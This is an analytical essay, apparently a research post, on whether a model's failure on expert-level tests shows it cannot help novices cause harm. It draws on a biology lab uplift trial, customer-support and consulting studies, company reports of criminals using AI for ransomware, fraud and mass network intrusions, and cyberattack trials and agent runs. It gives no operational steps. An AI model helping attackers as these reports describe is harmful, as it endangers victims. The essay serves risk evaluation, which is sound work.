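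The forecasters also estimated the risk that, in 2028, people would accidentally or deliberately cause a disease outbreak that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after learning the trial's results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. This seems reasonable, because the trial made a very large effect less likely but could easily have missed a moderate one.

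Parry and colleagues then asked forecasters to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the control group completed the core tasks. The median estimate of outbreak risk rose to 0.7%, so forecasters expected the risk only to about double with a fivefold gain in the laboratory. That would make sense if other obstacles, such as getting materials, still stopped many attackers, and if some outbreaks had nothing to do with novices. These estimates are opinions, and the experts among the forecasters had just misjudged the trial.

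### Why high test scores led to so little help

The models in the trial included o3, which had already beaten most virologists on a written troubleshooting test. The trial is therefore mainly evidence about what passing such a test shows. A model can beat experts on the test and still not give novices a large advantage in the laboratory.

Hong and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that the tests phrase questions as an expert would, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer. The other is that the novices didn't use the models as well as they could have. They averaged 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a picture, even though a photograph of the cells might have helped a model diagnose a problem.

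Participants' opinions of the models support both explanations. Between weeks two and eight, people with AI came to think it was helping them less, while people without it came to think it would have helped them more. Both groups reported similar effort and frustration, so the AI group's disappointment probably wasn't just a reaction to hard tasks.

The researchers found no clear link between how much novices used AI and whether they succeeded at cell culture, though one might have appeared if novices only needed more practice with AI. The margin of error was wide enough to include a strong link. Righetti, a co-author of the trial, argues in a post for METR that such trials may understate real-world help, because people can take a long time to learn to use a model well and others may spend months building tools that make it more useful.

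### Whether partial progress matters

Someone who accepts the rule-out inference can argue that if models that outscored experts gave novices so little help, models that score below experts presumably give even less. This is reasonable for models weaker than those of mid-2025, but most of the reassurance then comes from the trial, not from the failed test. The argument is much weaker for a newer model that fails a newer, harder test. GPT-6 Astra, for example, fails most of its attempts at the newest cloning tests but is far more capable than any model the novices used.

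A critic can answer that the AI group's progress through the earlier steps was itself help. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who get further may be more likely to finish eventually. An attacker could continue past eight weeks, study at home between sessions and ask other people for advice, none of which the trial allowed. An attacker might also find someone else to do the step that the model couldn't help with. A team needs only one person who can do each step, so a model that lets one more person do the easier work could be enough.

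Other features of the trial made the work easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified the cloning and didn't require anyone to combine the tasks into one project. After the trial ended, but before they knew who had used AI, they lowered the pass mark for virus production to match what their own staff could achieve. If only one novice in ten could set up a laboratory without help, the control group's 6.6% would fall to less than 1%. AI could still multiply that lower rate, and it might also help with the setup.

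The models' weakness at cloning may not last either. Hong and colleagues point to newer AI systems designed for biology that make far fewer errors with DNA sequences. An inability argument that relies on one hard step fails as soon as a model, or a tool that novices can use with it, gets good enough at that step.

### Laboratory evidence since the trial

No controlled laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models seems to be public yet. UK AISI says that in its internal studies, novices with access to a model have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and that those who used it more were more likely to succeed. But it gives no success rates and doesn't say how people without a model did. Heavier users may also have been more persistent, or may have kept asking questions because their experiments were still going.

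The institute reports that non-experts who used AI to write a virology protocol had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). Zhang and colleagues found a similar odds ratio, 4.16, on computer-based biology tasks. In the laboratory trial, the strongest result among the three core tasks was for cell culture, and it works out to an odds ratio of only about 1.8. AI therefore seems to help novices more with writing a plan than with carrying it out, though the studies used different tasks and participants.

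UK AISI also tests models on photographs and questions like those a novice might send from the laboratory, such as how to read an instrument. Until recently, the answers were far worse than a PhD student's advice, but in mid-2025 the institute saw models beat experts for the first time. This test is closer to what a beginner needs than most expert-level tests, and it covers some of the visual judgement that written questions miss. A low score on it would therefore be a better reason to doubt that a model could coach a novice. However, a model's skill with pictures wouldn't have helped the 40% of participants who never uploaded one.

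Righetti wants researchers to repeat the laboratory trial about every six months and use the results to check cheaper tests. The first trial cost $1.9 million, and developers released four new leading models while it was under way. Righetti says that adding another model is straightforward once researchers have recruited participants. He thinks the main obstacle is finding people who can run such trials.

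After seeing the results, the forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. If the 2030 forecast is right and 6.6% of the control group still succeeds, researchers would need about 650 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than eight times as many as in 2025.

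## Evidence from customer support, consulting and cybercrime

Few laboratory trials exist, but people of very different skill levels already use AI for real tasks in office work and computer crime. Studies of these users help show whether a beginner can benefit from an AI that is less skilled than an expert.

### New support agents with an imperfect assistant

In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents working for a large company that sells business software. The company introduced an AI assistant built on GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The assistant followed each conversation and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Agents got it at different times, so the researchers could compare those who had it with those who didn't have it yet.

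On average, agents with the assistant resolved 15% more problems per hour. Less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more. Agents with two months' experience and the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no assistant. The most skilled and experienced agents became slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell slightly.

The assistant was probably worse at the job than the best agents, yet it helped beginners a lot. The best agents followed more of its suggestions over time, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their work, so they would probably have written better replies by themselves. This is only indirect evidence that the assistant was weaker than an expert, because it never handled customers alone and so had no model-alone score. Reading the suggestions may also have interrupted skilled agents. *Generative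 AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, found that AI disrupted top performers' workflow.

The assistant may have been so useful, despite being a weaker helper, because it passed on what the best workers do, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue in a 2023 version of their paper. A model trained on many good and bad examples of a task can pick up the habits that set top performers apart, including tacit knowledge that nobody has turned into rules. This fits the agents' messages, since less skilled agents began to write more like skilled ones. Agents who followed the suggestions more closely also gained more. They seem to have learned from the assistant too, since they still did better when it temporarily stopped working than before they had it.

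If this explanation is right, a model can repeat experts' good answers to familiar problems without matching experts on unfamiliar ones. Expert-level tests consist mostly of unfamiliar problems, so a model could fail them and still teach a beginner a lot.

But a model needs examples of good work to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that the assistant sometimes made no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic. Models can learn common laboratory techniques from published protocols, but few public records exist of people successfully making biological weapons, and developers can filter some of that material out of the training data.

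The support job was also unusually favourable to beginners. The assistant read the customer's messages, so agents, unlike people in the Oxford medical-advice study, didn't have to work out what to tell it. The agents could already do the job, and most of their gain was in speed. The share of problems they resolved rose only a little. In the Alibaba experiment, AI improved agents' interactions with customers but not how well they resolved the underlying problems. A novice trying to make a weapon needs help doing something they otherwise couldn't, which may be much harder to provide than help working faster.

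### When bad advice makes people worse

Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023) gave some management consultants access to GPT-4, and the results support both sides of the argument. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, the model improved the consultants' answers on some tasks, and the less skilled consultants accounted for most of the improvement. But access could make people do worse on tasks outside the model's abilities.

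*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) suggests that AI's accuracy on some tasks and its clear, confident writing may give people the illusion that it is helping with other tasks too. Someone who relies on a model that fails an expert-level test could therefore do worse on the kinds of problem in that test than they would without it. This is one of the better arguments for inferring that a model that fails such a test cannot give a novice meaningful help.

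I think bad advice from an AI can lower consultants' performance more than novices', because novices do worse to begin with. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, novices with only the internet got about 5% of the virology troubleshooting questions right, so bad advice could have lowered their score by at most about five percentage points.

Suppose good advice adds g points to a person's chance of solving a problem and bad advice takes away l points. The person gains overall if the share of problems on which the model gives good advice is greater than

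l / (g + l)

In an invented example, a beginner solves 20% of problems alone, 70% with good advice and 10% with bad advice. Here g is 50 and l is 10, so the beginner gains if the advice is good on more than one problem in six. A professional solves 60% alone, 80% with good advice and 30% with bad advice, and gains only if the advice is good on more than three problems in five. A model that gives good advice half the time would raise the beginner's score from 20% to 40% and lower the professional's from 60% to 55%.

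A score leaves out some of the harm that bad advice could do to an attacker, such as wasting money or getting the attacker caught. But the example shows how a model that is no use to an expert can help a beginner, contrary to the idea that experts always benefit first.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 100 experiments, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the AI alone. This supports the assumption that novices using a model do no better than the model alone (A ≤ M), at least on average. But novices start so low that they could still gain a lot.

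### Low-skilled criminals

Cybercrime provides more direct evidence, because some offenders have used AI to do things they apparently couldn't do alone. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes a criminal in the UK who sold ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The seller had been active since at least January 2025 and charged between $400 and $1,200. Anthropic judged that the seller could not have written or fixed the more complex parts of the ransomware without its model Claude. The report does not give the number of victims.

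The same report describes North Korean workers who took remote jobs at Western technology companies under false identities. Earlier workers had years of specialist training. The ones using Claude seemed unable to write basic code or a professional email without it, yet they passed interviews and did work that satisfied their employers. Much of that work was ordinary web development, so the case shows that AI can bring a beginner to the level of an acceptable employee, well short of an expert.

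Another criminal in the report used Claude in an extortion campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations. Anthropic doesn't describe this person as unskilled, so the case is weaker evidence about novices.

*AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026), by Amazon's cloud computing business, AWS, describes a larger attack. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking individual or small group broke into more than 600 network security devices in over 55 countries. At several organisations, the attacker also took over the system that manages employees' accounts. AWS rated the attacker's own skill as low to medium and found that they relied on at least two companies' AI models throughout.

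At that time, no model had finished a simulated attack on a company's network that the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses as a test. The attack has 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps across all ten, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in six of ten attempts, according to the technology news site The Decoder, and UK AISI reported that this version was the first model to complete the attacks on both of its simulated networks.

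So in early 2026, a developer could have truthfully reported that its model failed this test. The attack that AWS describes would still have been good evidence against concluding that the model couldn't help a low-skilled criminal do real damage.

A developer could object that the test and the attack were very different, since the model has to get through one particular network by itself, while the attacker had ready-made tools and could choose among thousands of victims. In their notes, the attacker recorded repeated failures at anything beyond the simplest approaches. The AI's plans were technically accurate, but the attacker couldn't adapt them when something unexpected happened, and moved on whenever a target was well protected. So the test result was consistent with the narrower conclusion that beginners with AI would struggle against a target they hadn't chosen for its weakness.

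But criminals can choose their targets. The argument from the hardest step holds only if everyone has to complete that step, and this attacker avoided it by looking for victims with poor security. When each attempt takes little effort, a low success rate is also enough. If one attempt in a hundred works, someone who makes 60,000 attempts will succeed 600 times. A test of whether a model can break into one hard target doesn't measure how much it helps someone find easier targets or make more attempts.

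### Attacks without a control group

Company reports can't show how much of this damage was due to AI. AWS believes that an operation of this size would once have needed a much larger and more skilled team, but nobody can observe what the same attacker would have done without AI. Unskilled criminals were already using other people's tools to attack poorly protected systems.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) has the same weakness. It covers attacks between December 2025 and August 2026 and concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. In one case, a lone activist targeted European political parties, media and related organisations, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm attackers did with AI than they would have done without it, but its investigators saw only the attacks made with AI.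 The activist's prior skill is also unclear.

These cases are not a representative sample either. Anthropic says it selected the most notable ones, so readers can't tell how many beginners asked for similar help and made no progress. AWS learned about its attacker's failures only because the attacker had left their files on a publicly accessible server.

The harm was serious for the victims but far smaller than the catastrophes that developers' highest thresholds are meant to prevent. AWS thought the attacker might have been preparing to use ransomware but doesn't report that any was used. A developer could reasonably say that its model gave meaningful help with theft and extortion but not with a disaster. It would then need to state which of those harms the model's failure on the test was supposed to rule out.

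### Trials of beginners at hacking

Controlled trials avoid some of these problems. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes an early study by Meta in which 62 employees, half of them security experts, attempted hacking challenges. Everyone worked for an hour with a search engine, then for another hour with the Llama 3 405B model as well. Because everyone used the model second, practice or tiredness could have affected the comparison. The study's "novices" also had technical backgrounds and were probably more capable than most of the public.

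*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with a stronger design. UK AISI commissioned the trial from RAND, which ran it from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers divided 157 people into two roughly equal groups, one with AI and one without. Those with AI could use several leading models of 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. Everyone attempted three simulated attacks, each a series of linked tasks.

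On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical backgrounds. Novices who finished a challenge were 2.2 times as fast with AI, while those in the technical group were 1.4 times as fast. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. The gains in completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant.

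An 18-point gain would matter if it were real, but the trial was probably too small to detect it reliably. If between 10% and 40% of novices succeed without AI, a trial would need roughly 70 to 120 novices in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting such a gain. This trial had fewer than 80 people in each group, and only some of them were novices. Refusals may also have reduced the effect, because the model refused at least one request from half of the participants who had AI.

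AI helped novices most with the first questions in each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" and think it gave people some basic skills and the motivation to continue. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), which followed a beginner learning to solve security puzzles with an AI system, also concluded that AI gave the work a clear structure, which made it easier to start. Both findings are evidence against the idea that a model must match experts before it can help beginners.

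IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports a contrasting result from a three-day contest run by the training company Hack The Box, in which 120 teams used AI agents and 958 did not. Experienced teams gained considerably from AI, but less skilled teams had weaker results. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so those that used it may have differed from the others in ways that affected their scores. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that AI always helps beginners most.

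### When the model does the work

RAND's results quickly went out of date. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, gave the same challenges to Claude Code, a program that lets Claude carry out tasks on a computer, running two models that anyone could buy access to in April 2026, three months after the trial ended. The models solved every challenge, each in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The trial's participants had up to eight hours.

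The researchers used simple prompts that contained no real knowledge of hacking, and mostly intervened only when the program got stuck. But they did the prompting themselves, so the result doesn't show how often real novices would succeed. In at least one case, a model saved time by building on another model's earlier work on the same target. Nobody was defending the simulated systems, whereas a real company might notice and stop an attack.

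Still, this is a different kind of help from what the trial measured. A novice's score with a chatbot depends on how well the novice can follow its advice, but when an AI agent does the work itself, the novice's score should be close to the model's own. A failed test is then better evidence of safety, provided the test closely resembles the harmful task, because the novice can do little to make up for the model's failure. A pass is also more worrying, because the novice's lack of skill no longer offers much protection.

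It is risky to apply these results directly to biology, because laboratory workers often wait much longer to find out whether something has worked. A support agent learns within minutes whether a reply has worked, and a hacker can often tell at once whether an attack has succeeded. The slower feedback in laboratories may be one reason why AI gave novices no clear advantage on the core tasks in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

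But quick feedback can't be the whole explanation, because the people in RAND's trial also had it and nearly all failed the harder attacks. The large improvement came when better models began doing the work themselves. A novice in a laboratory still has to handle the cells and equipment, however good the model's advice is. The closest equivalent in biology would be a model that could run laboratory equipment and complete the whole process, an ability OpenAI already places at its Critical level.
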